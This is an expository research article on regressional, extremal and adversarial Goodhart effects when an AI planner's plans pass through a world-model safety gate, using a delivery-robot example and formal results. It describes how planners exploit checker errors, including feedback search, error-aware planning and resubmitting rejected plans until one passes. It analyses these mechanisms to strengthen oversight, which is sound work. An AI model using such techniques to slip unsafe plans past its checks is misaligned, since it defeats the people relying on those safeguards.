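# Regressional and adversarial Goodhart effects when an AI's plans are checked against a world model

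## The planner, the checking model and the four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with what it measures once somebody uses it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, and it applies wherever a decision-maker cannot observe a goal directly and uses a proxy instead, as when a school judges teaching by test scores. AI safety researchers care about it because a computer that searches thousands of options can optimize a proxy far more strongly than a person can.

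Checking an AI system's plans relies on a proxy of this kind. In several proposals for safe AI, one system, the planner, generates candidate plans and chooses among them, while a separate model of the world, the checking model, predicts each plan's consequences. A plan goes ahead only if these are acceptable. No checking model is exact, so some dangerous plans pass. The planner may find them by searching through enough candidates, or because it has information about where the checking model is wrong, and a defence against the first may not work against the second.

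### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the arrangement precisely, with three parts besides the AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier determines whether the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

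In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the policy qualifies if the number falls in a permissible set. No output can affect the world until the verifier approves it, and Dalrymple and colleagues call this checkpoint a "gate". They don't specify how developers build the AI system behind the gate, which may be an uninterpretable neural network, or limit how hard it searches.

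The strength of the guarantee depends partly on the world model and the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from black-box simulators up to models formally verified against the laws of physics, and verifiers from ad hoc testing up to short, readable proofs. They also ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects, allowing for everything that can happen and perhaps more. Learned models mostly fall short. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that they capture statistical regularities well but often leave out the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependencies on which a safety argument rests.

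Dalrymple and colleagues allow for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets a specification over n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, this lower bound is about 90%. But ε must hold along the plan the planner chose, and an error rate measured on ordinary plans does not guarantee that. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such systems fail, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that good calibration on average does not establish good calibration on the plans selected for execution, because planning repeatedly selects for the most favourable predictions.

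A gate only passes or rejects a plan, so it differs from a score that the planner tries to maximize. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely and then has no reason to push further. Some optimization pressure remains, because a planner usually has an objective of its own, such as speed or cost, and uses it to rank the plans that pass.

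### A delivery robot

For example, a small robot might carry parcels across a university campus. Its planner proposes routes and favours fast ones. The checking model is a simulator, and the safety specification requires the robot to stay at least half a metre from every person. The verifier runs the simulator on a proposed route and passes it if the smallest predicted distance between the robot and any person is at least half a metre.

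For a route r, let G(r) be the smallest distance in reality and M(r) the smallest distance in the simulator. The checker error is the difference:

$$E(r) = M(r) - G(r).$$

A falsely accepted route has M(r) ≥ 0.5 and G(r) < 0.5, so the simulator must have overestimated the distance by at least the amount that the true distance falls short of 0.5. For example, a route that actually passes 20 centimetres from a pedestrian is accepted only if the simulator overestimates the distance by at least 30 centimetres. Underestimates cause some good routes to be rejected, and errors that leave a route on the same side of the threshold don't affect whether it is accepted. Wang and colleagues use the term "decision-critical" for an error that alters a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan is feasible.

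How often the robot drives a falsely accepted route depends on the proposals as well as on the simulator. Suppose the simulator passes 90% of safe routes and 5% of unsafe ones. If 2% of proposals are unsafe, about one accepted route in 880 is unsafe. If selecting for speed raises the unsafe share of the planner's proposals to half, the figure becomes one in 19, even though the simulator is as accurate as before. In practice the 5% would change too, because some unsafe routes are more likely to pass than others, and search can favour those.

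Something similar happens in real planning software. *CriticJEPA* (2026) tested a planner with a learned world model in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze. In failed runs, 14.3% of the planner's intermediate targets lay within 0.8 metres of a wall and 2.34% lay inside one. Both kinds of target were less common in successful runs. This association alone does not show that the bad targets caused the failures.

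The direct way to find the checker error is to carry out plans that the model has already scored and compare the outcomes with the scores. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) did this in simulation for 900 candidates on each of 64 tasks, and its results suggest that not every failure is exploitation. In 17 of the 20 cases in which a standard planner failed to reach the full goal, the model rated a known working solution above all 900 recorded candidates, but the search never found it.

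The robot's specification can also be wrong, for instance if half a metre is too little near cyclists. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, since a formal stand-in for "harm" may track harm in normal situations but diverge from it under strong planning. The same reasoning applies to the simulator, because a route's approval depends on both. The faults still need separate names, since a better simulator doesn't help with a hazard that the specification leaves out.

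### Four ways for the check to fail

Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2017. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave them simple models and divided some of them further. In its basic set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and permits every state in which M reaches some threshold c. This is already a pass/fail check, and it doesn't require anyone to maximize M.

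In the 2018 paper, the regulator increases the pressure by raising c. The robot's operator instead keeps c at half a metre, and the pressure comes from the planner searching the permitted routes for fast ones. Raising c would add a safety margin for the robot, but searching harder at a fixed c would not.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. In the simple model, M equals G plus a normally distributed error, so a very high M is probably due partly to a high G and partly to a positive error. In the robot example, the simulator's distance estimates are off by a few centimetres in either direction, and the tight, fast routes that pass are disproportionately those whose distance it overestimated. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. Its severity varies a great deal and, according to the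 formal results that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws on, depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal.

In *extremal Goodhart*, selection reaches cases where the usual relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. The measure may be a simplification that was good enough for ordinary cases, like a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms are small in the observed range but large outside it. Or the world may follow a different rule past some boundary, as the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. If engineers fitted the robot's simulator to dry pavements at walking pace, a search for faster plans may select a route over a wet ramp, where the brakes work in the simulator but fail in reality.

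*Causal Goodhart* arises when acting on a measure, or on its causes, breaks its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind-farm planner who relies on measured wind speeds and then builds so many windmills that the wind changes. On the campus, the simulator may predict wide clearances in a side street because few people walked there last year, but sending many robots there could change where people walk. The action can invalidate the original relation even if that relation was well understood. Choosing among routes whose conditions the robots do not affect therefore cannot produce this effect.

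*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent, with a goal different from the regulator's, that exploits its knowledge of the measure. For the robot, this would be a planner that optimizes only for speed and proposes routes through glass-fronted lobbies because it has information that the simulator treats glass doors as open space. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, such an agent works through the other three mechanisms, by worsening the selection for noise, steering into an extreme region or intervening causally. Those three categories describe how the measure diverges from the goal, while the adversarial category identifies the agent causing the divergence and the knowledge it uses, so a single falsely accepted route can be both extremal and adversarial.

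### Search strength

A learned world model almost always ranks some possible plans wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models of an environment as exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the first ranks some policy A above another policy B while the second ranks B above A. It proves that, over the set of all policies that may vary with time, every pair of models has such an inversion unless the two order all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equal. An inversion doesn't always lead to a falsely accepted plan, because the gate may accept both policies or reject both. The theorem also shows only that inversions exist. Whether a planner reaches the bad plans depends on its search strength, meaning how much selection it applies.

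The simplest measure of search strength is the number of candidates. In "best-of-N" selection, a system draws N candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) varied N and compared a learned verifier with a sound verifier that executed the candidates. With the learned verifier, the winner's true reward peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, although its predicted score kept rising. With the sound verifier, the true reward rose across the whole range, reaching 0.83.

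Planners for robots more often work in rounds, and researchers then count the rounds, or iterations. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) describes a common version, the cross-entropy method. The planner samples action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each through the world model, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost and shifts the distribution towards them before sampling again. After a fixed number of rounds, it executes the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) uses 300 candidates per round, 30 rounds and five-step sequences, so the planner tests 9,000 candidates and the model predicts 45,000 transitions each time the robot replans.

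Candidate counts do not compare well across methods, because the later rounds of such a search start from a distribution that the earlier rounds have already moved. The third measure, distance from the starting distribution, deals with this. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity for how far one probability distribution lies from another. For best-of-N selection it has a closed form. If no two scores tie, the winner's percentile u has density $N u^{N-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

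$$D_N = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 512 this is about 5.2, and for N = 2,048 it is about 6.6. Quadrupling the number of candidates moves the winner only a little further out, but in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that was enough to ruin the result.

If a fraction p of random plans pass a gate, and the planner takes the first one that does, the gate alone produces a distance of −ln p. For a gate that passes one plan in a thousand, this is 6.9, slightly more than the distance from choosing the best of 2,048 plans. A strict gate therefore narrows the choice considerably before the planner ranks any plans. Part of that selection favours safe plans and part favours plans that the checker passes by mistake, and the distance does not distinguish between the two.

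The robot planner in *Back on Track* (2026) deliberately draws its candidates from around the action that the robot's existing policy would have taken. Implausible actions would push the world model away from its training data and produce errors that search can exploit. The restriction reduces this exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, and the candidates must still vary enough to include a useful correction.

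### What reaches the planner from the checker

Two planners of equal search strength can differ in how much information about the checking model reaches them.

In *blind search*, the planner generates its candidates without any feedback from the checking model. The clearest case is best-of-N selection, where the checking model picks a winner only after the planner has proposed every candidate. A blind planner for the delivery robot would write out a thousand routes and then submit them all for checking.

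*Feedback search* refines candidates using the checking model's verdicts, scores or gradients. In the weakest form, the planner slightly changes a rejected route and resubmits it, gaining at most one bit of information per attempt. The cross-entropy method uses numerical costs but treats the world model as a black box. Gradient-based planners use the most detailed feedback, because a gradient indicates how to change every part of the plan at once to improve the predicted outcome. Feedback search can exploit an error in the checking model without representing that error. If the simulator rates lobbies with glass doors as wide open, routes through them score well and the search drifts towards them, just as it would towards a street that really was open.

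*Error-aware planning* requires a system that represents where the checking model errs and uses this to choose plans. It could get this information from the model's internals, from past cases where the model's predictions failed, or from general knowledge about simulators. In principle, an experiment can distinguish error-aware planning from feedback search. Suppose the engineers fix the model's error about glass doors overnight and accidentally introduce a similar error about hedges. A new feedback search started the next morning drifts towards hedges, while an error-aware planner with yesterday's information still proposes the lobbies, at least until the rejections come in.

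A planner that knows about the simulator's errors isn't necessarily dangerous, since a careful one could use that knowledge to avoid regions where the simulator is unreliable. Wang and colleagues count it as a separate fault when the model labels a prediction unreliable and the planner treats it as certain anyway. How a planner uses its knowledge depends on its goal, which raises the question of adversaries.

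### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In machine learning, an adversarial example is any input that an optimizer has moved to where a model is wrong, whether or not a hostile agent is involved. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) called planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In its demonstration, on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, gradient-based planning through a learned model produced abrupt valve movements, and what actually happened differed widely from the model's prediction. The planner had no purpose at odds with the operator's. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) likewise described planners that exploit learned models by finding adversarial examples. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) uses the term in the same sense and reports a planner whose success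 rate fell from 0.56 after 11 iterations to 0.39 after 30.

Wang and colleagues classify the same behaviour as a *non-adversarial* failure. They say an attack requires a threat model, which specifies, among other things, the attacker's goals, access and knowledge of the system. They also warn against presenting robustness to random corruption as robustness to an adaptive adversary. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* similarly distinguishes exploitation by outside adversaries from exploitation by the optimizer itself.

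Adversarial Goodhart applies to attacks, in which an agent has its own goal and knows the measure. An ordinary planner has neither a goal of its own nor knowledge of the measure, so if it finds an adversarial example by searching too long against a learned model, the cause is regressional or extremal Goodhart.

Manheim and Garrabrant include a borderline case as a form of adversarial Goodhart, in which a regulator rewards an agent for scoring well on the measure and the agent's own selection then worsens the noise or reaches an extreme region. A planner whose developers reward it for passing the check fits that description, even though it may not know where the checker errs. An experiment can establish that a planner knows what the measure is without establishing that it knows where the measure fails.

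Each of the four effects therefore raises two empirical questions. The first is whether the share of the planner's selected plans that are falsely accepted grows as the planner searches harder, while its information about the checking model stays fixed. The second is whether the effect occurs at all in a planner that has no representation of where the checking model errs.

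## Theory: how selection for noise grows with search

Regressional Goodhart can occur even when the planner gets no feedback from the checking model and knows nothing about it. The simplest case, before adding a gate, is therefore a blind planner that generates n random plans and carries out the one with the highest score. As before, G is a plan's true value, M is its score and E = M − G is the checker error. We assume for now that E is independent of G.

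### Normal errors

Suppose G and E both follow normal distributions with mean 0. A plan with score m can have true value g only if its error is m − g. The probability of g given m is therefore proportional to the probability of that true value multiplied by the probability of that error:

$$p(g \mid m) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{g^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)} - \frac{(m-g)^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(E)}\right).$$

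The exponent is quadratic in g, so this is another bell curve, and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives g/Var(G) = (m − g)/Var(E), and therefore

$$\text{mean of } G \text{ given } M = m \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\; m.$$

If both variances are 1, the factor is one half. A plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and the other 2 is error.

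The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, and the largest of a million averages 4.86. Plan scores have variance 2, so the top score among that many plans averages √2 times these numbers, and on average half of it is true value.

| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
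| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The overestimate and the true value of the chosen plan both grow roughly as the square root of ln n, where n is the number of candidates. More search therefore still improves the chosen plan on average, despite the noise. But the noise wastes most of the effort of a million-candidate search, because a planner with error-free scores would reach a true value of 3.24 with only a thousand candidates.

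Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value and takes that estimate at face value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. The expected disappointment is larger when the options' true values are closer together. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the estimate of the chosen one is 0.85 too high on average. If their true values are one unit apart, it is 0.54 too high. At three units apart, it is only 0.07 too high, because the best option then has the highest estimate 98% of the time. (The original article gave 0.22 for the one-unit case because of a simulation error.) When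 a planner generates many near-identical variants of a good plan, their true values are nearly equal, so almost all the selection among them acts on noise.

A low correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring plans can be a misleading warning sign. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this correlation among the top-scoring fraction of options. With normal errors, it falls very slowly towards zero as the fraction shrinks, because the top plans all have similar scores while their true values still vary. An engineer who compared scores with outcomes among the hundred top-scoring plans out of a million might conclude that the scores had become worthless, even though selecting on them had raised the true value a great deal.

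### Heavy-tailed errors

These results change if extreme errors are more common. To score at least t, where t is large, a plan of true value 0 needs an error of at least t, and a plan of true value 1 needs an error of at least t − 1. Selection favours the better plan by the ratio of these two probabilities. With standard normal errors and t = 20, the ratio is about 300 million. With a power law, where the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, the ratio is 1.17 at t = 20 and 1.015 at t = 200, so a very high score gives almost no information about the plan's true value.

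Exponential errors lie on the boundary between these cases, because the ratio stays constant however high the threshold. For a normally distributed true value with variance 1, and errors of variance 1, the three possibilities are:

| Distribution of errors | Advantage of one extra unit of true value at high scores | Average true value as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | grows without limit | rises without limit |
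| Exponential | constant, about 2.7 to 1 | levels off at 1 |
| Power law | shrinks to nothing | rises at first, then returns to 0 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version. They call an error distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x, multiplied by e^{sx}, goes to infinity for every positive s. Their theorem about high thresholds has four conditions:

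- The true value and the error are independent.
- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- The tail of the true value is lighter than that of the error by more than a factor of t. Without this condition, a few selected plans with true values near t could keep the average up, even if they were rare.

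Under these conditions, the average true value of plans with M ≥ t converges to the average of all plans as t grows, so in the limit the search does no better on average than picking a plan at random.

The proof divides the true values into four ranges, using a cutoff h that grows slowly with t. Values below −h need an even larger error than usual, so they contribute little. Between −h and h, the tail of the error is so flat that selection barely changes the distribution of true values. Values between h and t − h need a moderately large error as well, and a high sum is much less likely to come from two moderately large quantities than from one enormous error. Values above t − h could produce a high score with only a small error, but they are far rarer than errors of the same size. In the limit, only the range between −h and h matters, so the average true value after selection approaches the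 average without selection.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If the probability of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible relative to that of an error above t as t grows, and true values have no upper bound, then the average true value of the selected plans grows without limit. This result also requires error and true value to be independent.

If errors are independent of true value, even heavy-tailed errors can't make the selected plans worse on average than plans picked at random. A better plan needs a smaller error to reach any threshold, so it always has at least as good a chance of selection. The average can still fall well below what a more moderate search would have achieved. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze a case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected plans first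 rises, then drops sharply back to where it began.

In the same case, the correlation between score and true value becomes negative among the top plans. When a power-law error exceeds a threshold, the average excess is proportional to the threshold. Suppose plans are selected if they score at least 3, and the density of errors falls as x to the power −3.5. A selected plan of true value 0 needed an error of at least 3, and its score averages 5. A selected plan of true value 1 needed an error of only 2, and its score averages 4.33. Among the selected plans, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for bounded goals. If the overall correlation between score and true value is 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

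The damage may also begin late. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worked example, where true values and errors both follow power laws but the errors have the thicker tail, selection does no harm until the planner selects about the top one in four million. Tests with a million candidates would not have revealed the harm. A recovery in true value may also be temporary. In their numerical calculations for log-normal errors, the true value rises, falls and then rises to a new high, though they caution that these calculations may be unreliable. Log-normal errors satisfy the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' theorem, so the second rise must also end.

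Heavy tails also make the distance from the starting distribution a poor measure of search strength. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if scores are heavy-tailed, a planner can in principle reach any average score at an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence. It does this by leaving most of its behaviour unchanged and occasionally picking a plan with an enormous error. With the 1/x³ tail, for example, a planner that picks plans with errors above 10,000 once in a thousand times raises its average error by about 15. Its divergence is only about 0.02, whereas the best of 512 plans has a divergence of 5.2. The theorem doesn't show how a planner would find such plans, and a blind planner would draw one with so large an error only once in a trillion attempts.

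### Errors that depend on the plan

A real simulator's errors are unlikely to be independent of a plan's true value. A plan may be bad because of something the simulator leaves out, in which case the simulator overestimates its value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the theory by dropping the assumption of independence. With normal distributions and a covariance c between true value and error, the average true value at a high score m is approximately

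$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(E)+2c}\; m.$$

They conclude that with normal errors, the true value still rises without limit as the score does, even if the error depends on the true value. But their theorem assumes that the true value varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive numerator. If the error varies more, the numerator can be negative. With Var(G) = 1, Var(E) = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so a plan with score 4 has an average true value of −1. The simulator overestimates bad plans so strongly that a blind search for high scores finds plans that are worse on average than random ones, even without heavy tails.

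Majka and El-Mhamdi also examine one specific pairing of heavy-tailed errors with true values, in which the worst plans tend to have the largest errors. In this case, selection drives the true value down to its minimum. The true value falls faster if the errors have a lighter tail, because an error of a given size then comes from an even worse plan. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the independent case. Majka and El-Mhamdi don't prove a general result for dependent heavy-tailed errors.

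Testing a simulator for bias might not detect such a problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but extreme errors are slightly more common for worse plans. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected plans falls without limit. Kwa and colleagues describe a milder case with normal errors. True values follow a standard normal distribution, and the error has variance 4 for true values between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. Almost all very high scores come from plans in that range, so the average true value can't keep rising. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because better plans within the range need smaller errors to reach the same score. With either limit, further search stops helping.

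El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a search using a model with one wrong parameter. They drew 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each with a model of users that underestimated how far recommendations change people's preferences. The scores correlated with the true values at 0.8. The version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best available version had a true value of 56,539.

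Developers would therefore like to know the distribution of their checker's errors before they rely on it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that this is impossible for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal and measure the discrepancy, and that developers can't predict when optimization will turn harmful. The argument is weaker for a simulator that predicts physical quantities, because an operator can measure how close a robot came to a pedestrian and compare the result with the prediction. But the extreme errors matter most, and a few thousand test drives provide little information about an error that affects one route in a million. Tails that appear light are also only partly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found roughly normal score distributions in most of their tests of two language reward models, and they suspect that strong optimization still harms such models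 because error and value are dependent.

### When the check is a gate

Kwa and colleagues mention one remedy, a score with an upper limit, which removes the reward for enormous errors. A gate is an extreme version of this. If the planner takes the first plan that passes, drawing more plans doesn't change the average risk of the plan it carries out.

If the planner instead ranks the passing plans by its own objective, the selection for noise can come back. Suppose a plan's true risk follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the checker's estimate adds an independent error with variance 0.25. A plan passes if its estimated risk is at most 0, and it counts as unsafe if its true risk is above 0. The planner looks for the passing plan with the highest payoff, which also has mean 0 and variance 1 across plans.

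If payoff is independent of both risk and error, passing plans have an average true risk of −0.71 at every payoff, and 15% of them are unsafe because of the gate's errors. In that case, a planner can search harder for high-payoff plans without raising the risk.

Now suppose payoff and true risk have a correlation of 0.5. In the robot example, fast routes might tend to cut closer to people. Among plans with payoff y, true risk has mean y/2 and variance 0.75. Adding the error gives an estimated risk with mean y/2 and variance 1. The standard formula for a normal distribution cut off at a threshold then gives the average true risk of the passing plans:

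$$\frac{y}{2} \;-\; 0.75\,\frac{\varphi(y/2)}{\Phi(-y/2)},$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution.

| Payoff | Plans that pass | Average true risk of passing plans | Average underestimate of their risk | Passing plans that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 3 | 6.7% | +0.05 | 0.48 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.6% | +0.38 | 0.71 | 79% |

A plan with payoff 5 has an expected risk of 2.5, so it passes only if its estimated risk is at least 2.5 lower than expected. Part of this difference is real, since some high-payoff plans are safer than their payoff suggests, and part is error. The two shares are proportional to the variances, as they were for the score, so on average three quarters is real and one quarter is error. The planner receives no information about the checker except which plans passed, but it still selects for the checker's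 errors, because dangerous plans have higher payoffs and high-payoff plans rarely pass unless the checker underestimates their risk. If safer plans had higher payoffs, the same search would make the accepted plans safer.

With these numbers, the effect grows slowly for a blind planner. About one candidate in 14,000 both passes and has a payoff of at least 3, and about one in 700 million both passes and has a payoff of at least 5. A planner that can steer towards high payoffs finds such plans much sooner. It can compute the payoff itself, so it needs no feedback from the checker.

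In this example, a stricter gate that requires an estimated risk of at most −1 lowers the average true risk at payoff 5 from +0.38 to −0.31. It passes about one in 4,300 of the plans with that payoff, compared with one in 160 before. Even with the stricter gate, the average rises above 0 again at payoffs of about 7.

Heavy-tailed errors would make the gate much less useful. To pass, a plan needs a reduction of at least y/2 in estimated risk, so y/2 corresponds to the threshold t in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. As the payoff grows, error accounts for almost all of that reduction, and the average risk of passing plans approaches y/2, the average for all plans with that payoff. At high payoffs, the gate still rejects nearly every plan, but the plans it accepts are on average no safer than the ones it rejects.

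### Resubmitting rejected plans

A planner may also submit a rejected plan again. Suppose the checker passes an unsafe plan with probability p and makes an independent error at each attempt. The plan fails all of n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it passes at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after a thousand attempts.

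The formula holds only if each attempt has a new, independent error. A deterministic simulator always returns the same result for the same plan, so resubmitting a plan achieves nothing. Errors can vary if the simulator has random elements, such as randomly placed pedestrians, or if the planner changes an irrelevant detail that happens to affect the prediction. Small changes usually leave much of the error in place, so the real probability lies between p and the formula's value.

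Resubmission also raises the share of accepted plans that are unsafe. In the earlier robot example, where the simulator passed 5% of unsafe routes, about one accepted route in 880 was unsafe. If the planner may submit each route up to ten times, and the simulator's errors are independent across attempts, nearly all safe routes pass, but so do 40% of the unsafe ones, and about one accepted route in 120 is unsafe.

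Independent errors are useful if the operator decides how to combine the repeated checks. A rule that requires a route to pass three checks accepts only about one in 8,000 unsafe routes, but it also rejects 27% of safe ones. Letting the planner retry until it succeeds makes unsafe routes more likely to be accepted.

### The Bayesian correction and its limits

Smith and Winkler correct for the optimizer's curse by treating each estimate as evidence about the option's true value. The decision-maker starts with a prior distribution, which describes how good such options usually are, and a model of how accurate the estimates are. They use Bayes' rule to compute a corrected estimate for every option, then choose the option with the highest corrected estimate. In the normal case, the correction multiplies each estimate by the shrinkage factor derived above. The winner of 100 candidates has an average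 raw score of 3.55 and an average corrected score of 1.77, which equals its average true value, so the expected disappointment is zero.

If all plans have the same prior and the same error variance, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, and the planner carries out the same plan with more realistic expectations. The choice can change when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a route with score 4 in a poorly mapped area, where the error variance is 3, has a corrected score of 1. A route with score 2.5 in a familiar area, where the error variance is 0.25, has a corrected score of 2, so the planner should choose it. With heavy-tailed errors, a planner with a correct model of the errors distrusts the very highest scores, and extra candidates then do no harm on average.

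*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that introduced many AI safety researchers to the problem, calls this solution rather straightforward. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski withdraws a similar claim he had made about regressional Goodhart. The corrected estimate is free of predictable error only if the prior is right, or at least if one of the hypotheses it includes is true, an assumption called realizability. Suppose an operator believes that the error variance is 0.25 when it is really 1. They then multiply scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the true value of the highest-scoring of 100 candidates falls short of its corrected estimate by 1.06 on average. With a million candidates the average shortfall is 2.06, so it still grows with search.

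Demski thinks the estimates need to be calibrated instead, meaning that no systematic adjustment based on their size would improve them. If plans rated above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner might correct all such ratings, even without a model of why they are wrong. But this requires data on many plans with such ratings, so calibration offers little protection at values that the learner has rarely encountered.

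A broad prior does not automatically solve the problem either. Demski points out that a system that maximizes the average over many hypotheses may completely sacrifice performance under the true one if that improves performance under enough of the others. The same can happen with a set of simulators. If nine simulators predict that the robot will pass a pedestrian at one metre and the tenth predicts a collision, the average predicted distance is 90 centimetres and the route is approved. A commenter on Demski's post suggested a different rule, under which the true hypothesis need not be in the set as long as any plan that is unacceptable under it is also unacceptable under some hypothesis in the set. For the robot, this means rejecting any route that at least one simulator predicts to be unsafe. Demski thought a formal version of this argument seemed possible.

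The checker can also fail by ignoring how the planner selected the plan. In the gate example, a Bayesian checker that uses the correct distribution of risk over all plans and the correct error variance multiplies every estimated risk by 0.8. Passing plans with payoff 5 have an average estimated risk of −0.32, which the checker corrects to −0.26, but their true average risk is +0.38. The correction is too low because the planner proposes plans with high payoffs, which are riskier than plans in general. The checker can fix this without a better simulator if it also uses the payoff. Given an estimated risk s and a payoff y, the average true risk is 0.75s + 0.125y, so the gate should require an estimated risk of at most −y/6.

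A route's earlier rejections are evidence that it is unsafe. With the robot's numbers and independent errors, a route that passes on its first attempt has about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, while one that passes only after three rejections has a 49% chance. A gate that keeps no record of rejections treats the two routes alike.

An operator can record payoffs and rejections, but an accurate prior for the plans that a strong search selects is harder to obtain. *AISC team report*, by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, notes that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the regions where designers have plenty of data about true values. The correction there depends almost entirely on prior assumptions about how reliable the proxy is.

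## Theory: leaving the region where the model holds, and acting on what it measures

The formulas for regressional Goodhart mostly treat the checker's error as random noise with a fixed distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* makes this assumption, which a commenter on the essay called implausible for most applications because people usually worry about a proxy that behaves differently in different domains. For example, a simulator may be accurate at walking pace but wrong at a sprint. Extremal Goodhart occurs when search moves plans into the region where the model is inaccurate, and causal Goodhart occurs when a plan changes the conditions that made the model accurate.

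### A search that runs into a boundary

Garrabrant illustrated extremal Goodhart with two correlated normal variables cut off at a circle. To put numbers on his example, let a plan's score M and its true value G be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose that only plans with M² + G² ≤ 16 can exist. As a plan's score approaches the maximum of 4, its true value must approach 0.

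The circle excludes only 0.3% of plans, so a test on a few hundred random plans would hardly reveal it. Without the circle, plans with score m would have an average true value of 0.8m, which rises without limit as m increases. With the circle, their true value cannot exceed √(16 − m²), and the average follows from the formula for a normal distribution cut off at that limit.

| Score | Average true value at that score | Share of plans that score at least this much |
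|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 1 in 47 |
| 3.0 | 2.07 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 3.5 | 1.67 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 3.9 | 0.75 | 1 in 2.3 billion |

The average true value peaks at about 2.1, near a score of 2.9, so a blind planner does about as well as it can with one or two thousand candidates. With a few billion, the winner scores about 3.9, but most of the true value is gone. With still more candidates, the winner's true value approaches 0, the average of all plans. Heavy-tailed errors don't cause this decline, because the circle also limits the error.

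### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into model insufficiency, where the model simplifies a law that holds everywhere, and change of regime, where the law differs beyond some boundary.

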